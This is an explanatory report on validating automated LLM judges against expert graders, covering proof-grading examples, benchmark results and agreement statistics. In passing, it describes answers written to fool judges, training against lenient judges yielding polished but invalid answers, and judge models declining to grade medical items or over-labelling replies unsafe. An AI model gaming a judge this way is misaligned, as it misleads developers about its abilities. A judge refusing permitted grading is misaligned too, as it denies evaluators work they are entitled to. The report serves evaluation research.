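# Validating automated judges against human experts on hard evaluation tasks

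## What automated judges do and what makes a task hard to judge

An automated judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades the answers of other language models. To measure how good a model is, researchers give it a few hundred tasks and grade its answers. A short script can grade an answer that is a number or a letter, but an essay, a proof or a page of medical advice needs a competent human reader, who is slow and expensive. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists lower cost among the main attractions of automated judges, along with the written explanation that a model can attach to each grade. But the judge can also be wrong. Validating it means having qualified people grade a sample of the same answers and checking how closely the two sets of grades match.

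Those grades affect how models are evaluated and trained. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring) help to determine which changes to a model count as improvements and can reveal safety problems before release. Of the 445 benchmarks it reviewed, from conferences held between 2018 and 2024, 17.1% used a language model as judge for at least part of the scoring and 3.1% used nothing else. Exact matching against a known answer was far more common, at 81.3%. Judges also supply rewards in training, where a model practises on tasks and its scores determine which answers are reinforced. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growing interest in judging by written criteria to its usefulness for training in fields where answers are otherwise difficult to verify.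 If a judge accepts polished answers that make no sense, training against it will tend to produce a model that writes them.

### One answer on its way through a judge

Take an exercise from a first course in analysis: prove that a function f, continuous on the closed interval from 0 to 1, is uniformly continuous there. Continuity at a point x means that for any tolerance ε, however small, there is some distance δ within which f stays less than ε away from its value at x. The distance may differ from point to point. Uniform continuity demands a single distance that works at every point. Suppose a model submits this:

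> Fix a tolerance ε. Since f is continuous, every point x has a distance δ(x) > 0 within which f stays less than ε away from f(x). Let δ be the smallest of these distances. Then δ is positive and works at every x, so f is uniformly continuous.

The theorem is true, the vocabulary is right, and a lay reader would probably pass the proof. An expert fails it at the third sentence, because the interval contains infinitely many points, so there are infinitely many distances, and an infinite collection of positive numbers need not have a smallest member (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all positive and approach zero). The argument also never uses the endpoints of the interval, so it would also imply that 1/x is uniformly continuous strictly between 0 and 1, which is false.

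To grade this answer automatically, software pastes the exercise and the proof into a template of instructions, the prompt, sends the whole text to the judge model and extracts a verdict from the reply. Li and colleagues write the general scheme as a function:

(result, explanation, feedback) = E(type of evaluation, criteria, item, references)

The references are optional. The result can be a score, a category such as pass or fail, or a ranking.

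*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a widely copied prompt. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to write a short explanation, and to finish with a rating from 1 to 10. A default judge is a general-purpose model given a generic prompt like this one, with no material on the particular problem and no training on expert grades. Of the six factors, only accuracy bears directly on the false step, so the proof could lose marks for accuracy and still get a respectable rating.

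Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, scores proofs at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1.0 and counts 0.9 or more as a pass. A fundamental logical failure scores 0.25, and an oversight in exposition scores 0.9. So a judge that mistakes the false step above for a slightly hasty sentence turns a fail into a pass.

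All of this is pointwise grading, in which the judge grades one answer at a time. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Listwise grading, which is less common in this literature, ranks a whole batch. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) states that pairwise grading agrees better with humans because the judge can compare the answers with each other, but that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, or 90 calls if the judge sees every pair in both orders, a usual precaution because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. Pairwise verdicts are also more influenced by length and tone, while pointwise scores are more easily manipulated by answers written to deceive the judge.

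Scoring answers individually and comparing them in pairs can give contradictory results. Li and colleagues describe a judge that gives one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefers the second in a direct comparison. For hard tasks, pairwise grading has the further drawback that a preference doesn't show whether either answer is good, since the judge picks a winner even when comparing two invalid proofs.

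### What a judge can have besides the answer

The criteria in the prompt can be much more specific than "accuracy". A rubric is a list of criteria for grading, and a marking scheme is a rubric for one problem that lists the steps that earn or lose points. For the exercise above, a marking scheme might give at most 0.25 to any proof that takes the smallest of infinitely many distances without justifying that step. A reference solution is a correct worked answer for the judge to compare against. An informed judge is an untrained model given such material.

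*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, as judges of student answers to high-school exam problems. The judge receives the problem, a reference solution with a rubric for each step, and a student's answer. It analyses the student's steps against the rubric, then returns a score with a written rationale. Even with the reference solution and rubric, no model matched the expert's exact score on more than 38% of the 224 answers. On a random subset of 50, a second human grader using the same rubric matched the first 82% of the time.

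A trained judge is a model whose parameters have been fitted to graded examples. *FairJudge* (2026) lists PandaLM, JudgeLM, Prometheus and Auto-J among the earlier models built or adapted for judging. The training examples need not come from experts. Prometheus, for example, was trained on synthetic feedback, according to *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025).

The standard for all these judges is the expert rater, a person qualified in the field of the task. Researchers differ in how strictly they define "expert". Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 people with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science and gave each only problems from the areas they publish in. Zheng and colleagues called their 58 raters experts because most were graduate students and more skilled than the average crowd worker.

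### From MT-Bench to JUDGE-BENCH

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published the result that made automated judging respectable. They introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They had six models answer the MT-Bench questions, collected about 3,000 human votes on pairs of answers, and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the raters themselves.

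Those percentages exclude ties, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 reversed its choice when the two answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and the raters and 63% among the raters, so the two rates are still close but lower. Also, the raters' votes were for the reply they liked better in general conversation, which is quite different from judging whether a specialist would accept it.

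The same paper reports early evidence on that point. The researchers gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two weaker models. GPT-4 graded each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 gradings. With the default prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced these failures to 6. When GPT-4 wrote its own solution separately and was then given that solution as a reference, the number fell to 3.

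The headline figure became better known than the warning. New benchmarks made the judge part of their scoring. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes one, Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of a fixed baseline model.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran a broader check in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 existing datasets with over 70,000 human-graded items, and had 11 models repeat the grading, mostly using the instructions the human raters had received. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, as Cohen's kappa, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The ceiling estimates how closely a single human rater matches the pooled human verdict, and is available only for datasets that kept several raters' individual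 grades.

| What the raters judged | GPT-4o against the human raters | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies follows an instruction | 0.84 | – |
| The same, with bad replies written to fool a judge | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is faithful to a news article | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a piece of logical reasoning is sound | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Severity of medical questions and risk in the answers | 0.01 | – |
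| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | −0.24 | 0.27 |

So the same model was nearly as good as a human on one task and useless on another. The two safety results need careful interpretation. Models often declined to grade the medical items, and the researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random ones, which pulls agreement towards zero. On the chatbot replies, the models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe". But an evaluator using any of these judges on those tasks would have encountered the same behaviour.

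When humans graded on a scale, all 11 models tracked non-expert raters better than expert ones. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that lay raters may go by surface features, which models pick up easily, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field, but they call this speculative. The comparison also averages over different datasets (professional translators graded some of the machine translations, while lay raters judged telephone dialogue), so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The researchers advise validating a judge on the particular task before using it.

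Newer models have long since replaced the ones in both studies, so the percentages are dated. There is still disagreement about how far a good result on chat carries over to other work.

### What makes a task hard to judge

In this report, a hard task is one whose answers only a specialist can assess and which has no short answer that a program could check. A research-level problem that nearly everyone fails to solve is not hard in this sense if its answer is a single number that a script can check. Gonzalez and colleagues note that FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, uses only closed-form answers so that a program can check them. Software can in principle check proofs too, if someone writes them in a formal language such as Lean, but the work this takes limits how many a benchmark can include.

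Judging is easiest when the judge is given the correct answer and only has to compare the response with it. Han and colleagues tested 54 models on this task, using 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Twenty-seven of the models agreed with the human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Several problems arise at once when no correct answer is supplied, or when the supplied answer is a two-page argument.

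A judge grading without a reference needs specialist knowledge of its own, and Li and colleagues warn that such grading works poorly in domains where the model lacks it. A judge that has the knowledge can still misgrade. Zheng and colleagues show that GPT-4 misgraded elementary sums it solved correctly when asked separately, because the wrong answers it was shown misled it.

A flaw may also sit in one step of a long argument. A twenty-line proof with one false line is not a valid proof, but a reader who forms an overall impression will rate it as about 95% correct. Mao and colleagues saw something like this in their strongest disagreements between judge and expert, where the judge seemed to accept work that was only roughly correct. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured how seven judges reacted to small edits, some of which changed the judged quality of an answer and some of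 which did not. Judges that held steady under the harmless edits (scoring 0.945, where 1 is perfect) scored only 0.319 on responsiveness to the edits that mattered. A judge can therefore be very consistent and still miss a flaw in a single sentence.

A task can also be hard to judge when it has several valid answers. The uniform continuity exercise has at least two standard proofs. One covers the interval with finitely many small pieces, which guarantees a smallest distance. The other assumes the theorem is false and uses a convergent sequence to derive a contradiction. The two proofs have so little text in common that a judge that grades by similarity to the first will fail the second. Gonzalez and colleagues told their human graders to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever its method.

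Finally, a task can be hard to judge because the candidates are close in quality. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were similar in strength, and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. Average agreement therefore depends heavily on which pairs are included. *JudgeBench* (2024), a different benchmark from JUDGE-BENCH, consists of difficult pairs in which only one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, using the Arena-Hard prompt, picked the correct answer in 56.57% of them.

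## How expert labels are produced and how far they can be trusted

An expert label, the grade against which researchers test a judge, comes from one expert or from several who agreed on it together. A validation can be no more reliable than its labels, because researchers will count a correct judgment as an error if the label is wrong, and will count a mistaken one as a success if the expert missed the same flaw.

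### Building a validation set

A validation set is the answers that both the experts and the judge grade. The answers should span the whole range of quality, since a set of mostly good answers has too few bad ones to measure how often the judge passes them. They should also come from several models, in case the judge responds to one model's style. Some kinds of answer are so rare that a random sample contains too few to test the judge on them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) built judges of how chatbots report the news and oversampled the rare categories. It also tuned the judges on one part of the graded answers and tested them on another.

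The next step is to find graders who know the field. Goldfarb and colleagues gave candidates practice cases, some with agreed scores and some ambiguous, to see how carefully they reasoned rather than whether they reached the expected answers.

Graders need written criteria and then a calibration round, in which they all grade the same few answers, compare results and agree on rules for borderline cases. For the faulty proof of uniform continuity above, one grader might give 0.25 because the key step is false, while another might give 0.5 because a standard argument repairs that step. Both understand the mathematics, but they disagree about how much credit a proof with a repairable error deserves, and a rule can settle that before the real grading begins.

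In the real grading, each expert works without seeing the other experts' grades, the judge's grade or, ideally, the name of the model that wrote the answer. The assignment of answers to graders also matters, because a lenient grader who receives most of one model's answers will raise that model's average even if its answers are no better. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated segments from professional translators. The translators' scores differed considerably, and the researchers attributed this mainly to harshness, with some translators marking an error as minor and others marking it as major. They recommend that one grader handle every model's answer to a given task and that all graders take equal shares of the work.

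Finally, a second expert independently grades some or all of the answers, which shows how often experts disagree. A discussion, a third expert or a vote then decides the final label. Researchers should keep the first-round grades, because the final labels don't show where the experts first disagreed. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, Spurthi Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts. More than half of the papers did not report whether the human graders agreed with each other, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

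### ProofBench and QEDBench

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 graded proofs. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each attempted 145 problems from six mathematics competitions. Five graders scored the proofs from 0 to 7, the usual olympiad scale. All five had experience at the level of a national olympiad or the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition.

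Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the problems and their reference solutions. One problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Its scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. A proof with a flaw in the last part can earn at most 5.

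Ma and colleagues chose Gemini after a pilot in which two experts rated grading schemes by Gemini and o3. The experts complained that many schemes gave credit for merely stating a lemma, and that several deducted points for small calculation errors even though the prompt forbade it. After revisions to the prompt, experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset to be reasonable and of high quality. Graders could depart from a scheme and were told to credit valid proofs that took a different route.

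After a calibration phase, 41% of the solutions went to more than one grader. The graders' scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, compared with 34% if they had picked at random from the eight possible scores. They settled disagreements by discussion. Agreement within one point is a looser standard than exact agreement, and one point can separate a complete proof from one with a gap. In about 22 of the roughly 180 solutions with more than one grader, the experts were two or more points apart. The remaining 59% of solutions have a single grade. If they are similar, a second expert would have disagreed with around 30 of those grades by at least two points.

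Gonzalez and colleagues spent far more expert time on QEDBench. Their 48 specialists spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof for all its graders combined. Each problem went to two experts where possible, and a third decided when they disagreed. Graders scored each proof on the six-level scale, wrote a justification, and marked errors in the proof itself, so a later reader can trace a disputed label to a particular line. A model that failed to return a proof after repeated attempts automatically received a 0, so any such label records a technical failure rather than an expert's opinion.

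Here too, a model drafted the criteria. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote them, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts revised them to match their own standards. Each problem has two rubrics. One follows the style of an undergraduate course, with textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations, and the other permits steps that a specialist would find trivial. The experts graded only with the second rubric.

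Five people who calibrate together should grade consistently, but they may share a blind spot. Forty-eight specialists know their areas better, but only a few of them grade each area. If the combinatorics graders were unusually harsh, the data would look the same as if the models were weak at combinatorics.

### When more than one grade is reasonable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that many tasks lack the single right grade that adjudication assumes. They use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that the criteria allow several readings, so a single rater could defend more than one grade. For example, a rater asked whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. The usual method, forced choice, makes the rater pick one. Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting response sets instead, in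 which the rater marks every grade that could reasonably apply.

Suppose that, of 100 raters, 20 accept only "toxic", 50 accept only "not toxic" and 30 accept either. If those 30 split evenly when forced to choose one, the count is 35 to 65. The count would be the same if 35 raters accepted only "toxic" and 65 accepted only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice data can't distinguish such cases unless the task has an option for every combination of reasonable answers. Here that would mean adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it when both answers are reasonable.

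Human raters and automated judges may resolve ambiguous cases differently, which lowers their measured agreement even when neither is mistaken. For example, a judge that always calls an ambiguous comment toxic will disagree with raters who lean the other way. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected for their agreement with forced-choice ratings sometimes performed as much as 30% worse than judges selected with response sets. On toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions.

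Graders have less room for reasonable disagreement about proofs, because a mathematical claim, such as that a set of numbers has a smallest member, is either true or false. They can still reasonably differ over whether a skipped step is trivial. The two QEDBench rubrics address this by specifying the reader, since a proof may be complete for a specialist but not for a second-year student.

Medical advice and news reporting leave more room for experts to disagree. Goldfarb and colleagues use the term "reasonable pluralism" for cases where qualified experts disagree deeply. They pass such cases to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree. The vote produces a label but, as they acknowledge, hides the disagreement. An automated judge whose answer matches that of a well-informed minority then gets the same mark as one whose answer is plainly wrong.

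### More answers or more graders

Experts can spend their time grading new answers or regrading old ones. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice for evaluations in general by simulating a budget of N × K ratings, with N items rated K times each. The simulator draws the human ratings and model A's outputs from the same distribution, fitted to real data, and mixes noise into model B's outputs, so model A is better by design. The study tested which split between items and ratings per item shows this most reliably. It covered budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item, and counted a result as significant at p ≤ 0.05.

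The answer depended on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy reduces each item's ratings to the most common one, while total variation compares the full distribution of ratings. The table shows the smallest budget that reached significance with a moderate amount of noise, and the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Ratings simulated | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
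|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs: point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs: job transitions | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings, and reaching that minimum almost always took more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few. But they find that more items help more than extra raters for matching the majority vote, and four of the five accuracy results above fit that. Related simulations also suggest using more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that fewer items with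 more ratings each can make results more reproducible. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' habits persisting across items, the best number of raters for the chatbot-safety data rose from 40 to 100 under one measure.

The figure of more than ten raters does not apply directly to expert grading. It comes from tasks such as rating toxicity and safety, where opinions vary and researchers want to measure some of that variation. When experts disagree about a proof with a false step, one of them most likely missed the error, and a second reader and an adjudicator can fix that without a panel of ten. Pandita and colleagues also compared two models rather than a judge with experts, and they did not check their results on newly collected ratings. Some of their best ways of dividing the ratings use very few items. For example,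 1,000 ratings at 120 per item cover about eight comments, and eight proofs could not represent the ten branches of mathematics in QEDBench. Grading every QEDBench proof ten times would take at least 5,000 hours.

The translation study is a closer comparison because its raters were professionals. Riley and colleagues repeatedly simulated small studies by sampling from their ratings, then checked whether a second study preserved every significant difference between translation systems found in the first. For a fixed number of ratings, one rating per item on twice as many documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings per item. The agreement figures suggest that this is because much of the noise in individual ratings averages out across documents. On single documents, two translators' rankings of the systems matched only loosely, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.40 for German and 0.29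 for Chinese (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Over all the documents they shared, the figures were 0.69 and 0.85.

Validating a judge depends more on individual labels, because each wrong label can count as an error by the judge. For hard tasks, it therefore seems sensible to have one expert grade most answers, so that the grading covers many of them, and to have a second expert grade a large enough share to measure how often experts disagree, roughly as ProofBench did. Extra graders are most useful where several grades are defensible.

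### Graders who see a model's suggestion

Experts could save time by reviewing a model's grades instead of grading from scratch. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels, using 410 crowdworkers. In the main part of the experiment, workers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's tags as text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

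The majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when workers saw no suggestions and by 81–87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions were presented. The researchers scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's tags that the humans also chose) and recall (the share of the humans' tags that the model also chose) into one number from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Its tags were the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the human labels. The open model Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

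Double grading would not have exposed the problem, because the suggestions bias all the graders in the same direction. All five workers chose 38% of GPT-4's tags when the tags were already highlighted, compared with 8% when they were not. The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster.

These participants were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would be less swayed by a model. A mathematician who has already found a false line in a proof has no reason to defer to the model, but one who hasn't found it yet may read less critically after seeing a score of 7 out of 7. Until someone tests this with experts, hiding the judge's grades from them is an easy precaution.

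The same concern applies, less strongly, to ProofBench and QEDBench, because models drafted the grading criteria in both. A draft rubric suggests to a grader which steps matter, even though it doesn't say what score to give. The judges in QEDBench include the two models that wrote and checked its rubrics. When Ma and colleagues gave a judge a different rubric from the one the experts had used, the judge agreed with the experts less. So some of the agreement between judges and experts comes from using the same rubric.

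### Checking the experts before the judge

Goldfarb and colleagues, most of them at Forum AI, which builds judges of this kind, test the experts before they test the judge. At least two experts apply the written standards to the same answers without seeing each other's labels. The researchers then compute Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. If alpha is below 0.67, senior experts look for ambiguities in the standards and revise them. Once the standards are final, the researchers adjust only the judge, so that the labels aren't changed to suit it. To pass its test, the judge has to reach an F1 above 0.70 against the adjudicated labels on answers held back from its development.

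It makes sense to test expert agreement first, because if two experts can't apply a standard consistently, a judge's score against their labels means little. On the held-out answers, the experts reached an alpha of 0.83 for classifying the sources that a chatbot cited, and the judge's F1 score was 0.81. The alpha and F1 were 0.69 and 0.97 for recognising state-controlled outlets, and 0.72 and 0.86 for judging neutrality. The agreement test is less strict than it looks, since the 95% confidence intervals for alpha reach down to 0.52 for state-controlled outlets and 0.60 for neutrality. On a fourth task, identifying political lean, the experts reached only 0.65. The researchers reported the judge's score of 0.79 anyway, while continuing to revise the protocol.

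They justify the F1 threshold only by saying that 0.70 indicates moderate agreement for most everyday tasks. That is a low bar for hard tasks. Suppose experts pass 100 answers and fail 100, and the judge makes equally many mistakes in each direction. With an F1 of 0.70, the judge passes 30 of the 100 bad answers and fails 30 of the 100 good ones.

F1 also depends on the mix of passing and failing answers. If experts pass 80% of a set, a judge that passes everything has an F1 of 0.89 for the "pass" category and 0 for "fail". Weighting the two by their frequency gives 0.71, so a judge that detects no errors clears the 0.70 threshold. The simple average is 0.44, well below it. Goldfarb and colleagues publish both kinds of average, and all four of their judges exceed 0.70 on both, so their results don't depend on which average is used. Anyone who borrows the threshold should also check the simple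 average and the share of failed answers that the judge passes.

Both tests can also succeed when the standards leave something out. Tallam gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. If the rubric covers only factual accuracy, the experts and the judge can all pass the answer, and a citizen who follows it still misses the deadline.

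## Measuring how well a judge agrees with experts

Once the expert labels are final, every answer in the validation set has two grades, one from the experts and one from the judge. A researcher then has to summarise how well the grades match, and their agreement can look good on one measure and poor on another.

Suppose experts grade 100 proofs and pass 80. The judge passes 78 of those 80 but also passes 14 of the 20 that the experts failed.

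| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Experts fail | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The next table shows the common measures calculated from these counts. Some measures need numeric scores, so a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In the formulas, j is the judge's score for an answer, e is the experts' score and n is the number of answers.

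| Measure | Question it answers | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (Po) | How often do the two grades match? | matching grades / n | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | How much better than chance is the match between two graders? | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) | 0.35 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How much better than chance is the match among any number of graders? | 1 − Do / De | 0.34 |
| Macro F1 | How well does the judge identify both passes and fails, if the two count equally? | (F1 for "pass" + F1 for "fail") / 2 | 0.67 |
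| Pearson correlation (r) | Do the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts'? | Σ(j − mean j)(e − mean e) / √[Σ(j − mean j)² × Σ(e − mean e)²] | 0.41 |
| Mean absolute error | How far is the judge from the experts on a typical answer? | Σ abs(j − e) / n | 0.16 |
| Signed bias | Does the judge score too high or too low on average? | Σ(j − e) / n | +0.12 |
| Leniency rate | What share of the bad answers does the judge pass? | bad answers passed / bad answers | 70% |
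| Harshness rate | What share of the good answers does the judge fail? | good answers failed / good answers | 2.5% |

### Why 84% agreement can be a poor result

Agreement of 84% sounds respectable, but a program that passed every proof without reading it would agree with the experts on 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Pe is the agreement expected from two graders who pass proofs at the observed rates but choose which ones at random. They would both pass a proof 0.80 × 0.92 = 73.6% of the time and both fail it 0.20 × 0.08 = 1.6% of the time, so Pe is 0.752. With an observed agreement of 0.84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or about 0.35. The program that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. On the conventional scale that Han and colleagues use, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

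Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement, here 0.16, and De is the disagreement expected between two grades drawn at random from the pool of all 200. The pool has 172 passes and 28 fails, so De is about 0.242 and alpha is 0.34. With two graders, alpha and kappa are usually close. Alpha is more convenient for expert panels because it allows any number of graders and can handle answers that some of them skipped.

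F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a researcher can calculate it for either verdict. It is 0.91 for "pass" and 0.43 for "fail", because the judge marked only 6 of the 20 bad proofs as "fail". Macro F1 is the simple average of the two scores.

The leniency rate shows the judge's main fault more plainly than the other figures do. The judge passes 70% of the bad proofs, so anyone relying on it would believe that the evaluated model wrote valid proofs 92% of the time rather than 80%. It would also make good and bad models look similar. If a second model's proofs were valid only 60% of the time, a judge with the same error rates would pass 86.5% of them, shrinking a real difference of 20 points to 5.5.

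Percent agreement also depends on the mix of answers. With the same leniency and harshness rates, the judge would agree with experts on 64% of a set that was half bad and 94% of a set that was 5% bad. Kappa would vary less, at 0.28 for the first set and 0.31 for the second. The two error rates stay the same as long as the flaws are equally hard to spot, so they are the figures to use when correcting a model's score for the judge's errors. However, they are imprecise when the sample is small. The 70% leniency rate comes from 20 bad proofs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%.

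### Correlation and inflated scores

Many experts score answers on a scale rather than passing or failing them. Ordinary kappa then treats a 6 against a 7 as just as bad as a 0 against a 7. Weighted kappa makes larger disagreements cost more:

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

The sums run over every combination of an expert grade and a judge grade. O is the share of answers with that combination, E is the share expected by chance, and w is the penalty, usually the distance between the two grades or its square. With squared distances on ProofBench's 0–7 scale, a one-point disagreement has a penalty of 1 and a seven-point disagreement has a penalty of 49. But the penalty does not depend on the pass mark. If a judge often gives a 6 to proofs that experts graded 5, its weighted kappa falls only slightly, even if 6 is the pass mark and each of those errors passes a flawed proof.

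A more serious problem is that correlation ignores any constant difference between the judge's scores and the experts'. The formula subtracts each grader's average before comparing the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result. Suppose experts give four proofs 0, 2, 4 and 5 points, and the judge gives them 2, 4, 6 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge's mean absolute error is 2 points and its signed bias is +2. With a pass mark of 6, the judge would pass two of the proofs and the experts would pass none.

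Correlation is still useful when only the ranking matters, since a judge that adds 2 points to every score ranks models correctly. But judges rarely inflate scores so evenly, and one that adds more points to bad proofs than to good ones can keep a high correlation while making the models look closer in quality than they are. Signed bias needs to be reported with the mean absolute error, because generous and harsh errors cancel, and a judge can have no bias on average while being wrong on most answers.

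### What to compare the result with

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no established cut-off for acceptable accuracy, F1, kappa or correlation. The highest figure a competent grader could reach depends on the task. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, computed Krippendorff's alpha among the human graders of 20 datasets and found that it ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. It therefore makes sense to compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Both need to be measured on the same answers, because agreement depends on how difficult the answers are and how many are bad. If experts double-grade only an easy subset, their agreement will be higher than they or the judge could reach on the rest.

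The judge and the experts also need to be measured against the same reference. Researchers often compare the judge's agreement with the experts' majority label to the rate at which two individual experts agree, which favours the judge. If three experts each give the right verdict on 80% of proofs and make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but their majority verdict is right 90% of the time. A judge that is right on 75% of the proofs will agree with that majority 70% of the time, so it appears to beat the experts' 68% although it is worse than each of them. The judge should instead be compared with a fourth expert of the same standard, who would agree with the majority 74% of the time.

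Something similar happened in the part of MT-Bench that Calderon and colleagues used. Pairs of experts gave the same label 66% of the time, and GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, but GPT-4o still failed their test.

Shared mistakes also raise a judge's agreement with the majority, and no comparison with the same experts can reveal them.

With a proper expert level in hand, a researcher can say how much an improvement to a judge is worth:

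share of the gap closed = (improved judge − default judge) / (expert level − default judge)

Suppose the judge in the table above is the default, and a marking scheme cuts its leniency rate from 70% to 40% without changing its harshness rate, so it now agrees with the experts on 90 proofs. Suppose also that a second expert agrees with the labels on 94 proofs, passing 3 of the 20 bad ones and failing 3 of the 80 good ones. The marking scheme then closes 60% of the gap between the default judge and the second expert in percent agreement (6 of 10 points), 64% in kappa and 55% in leniency. The share of the gap closed therefore means little unless the measure is named. It is also unstable when the default judge is already close to the experts, because dividing by a small gap turns noise into large percentages.

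All three numbers must come from the same answers, but published results don't always allow this. In RealMath-Eval, for example, the second human graded only some of the answers that the judges graded, so the distance between the two humans can't serve as an exact denominator.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test, or alt-test, is designed to decide, yes or no, whether a judge is an acceptable substitute for one more human grader. It needs at least three people, such as three experts who pass or fail the same proofs, and usually 50 to 100 answers.

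1. Leave out Expert A. For each proof, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as A. For numerical scores, the test uses the size of the error instead.
2. Calculate ρf, the proportion of proofs on which the judge matches the others at least as well as A does, and ρh, the proportion on which A matches them at least as well as the judge does. A tie counts towards both.
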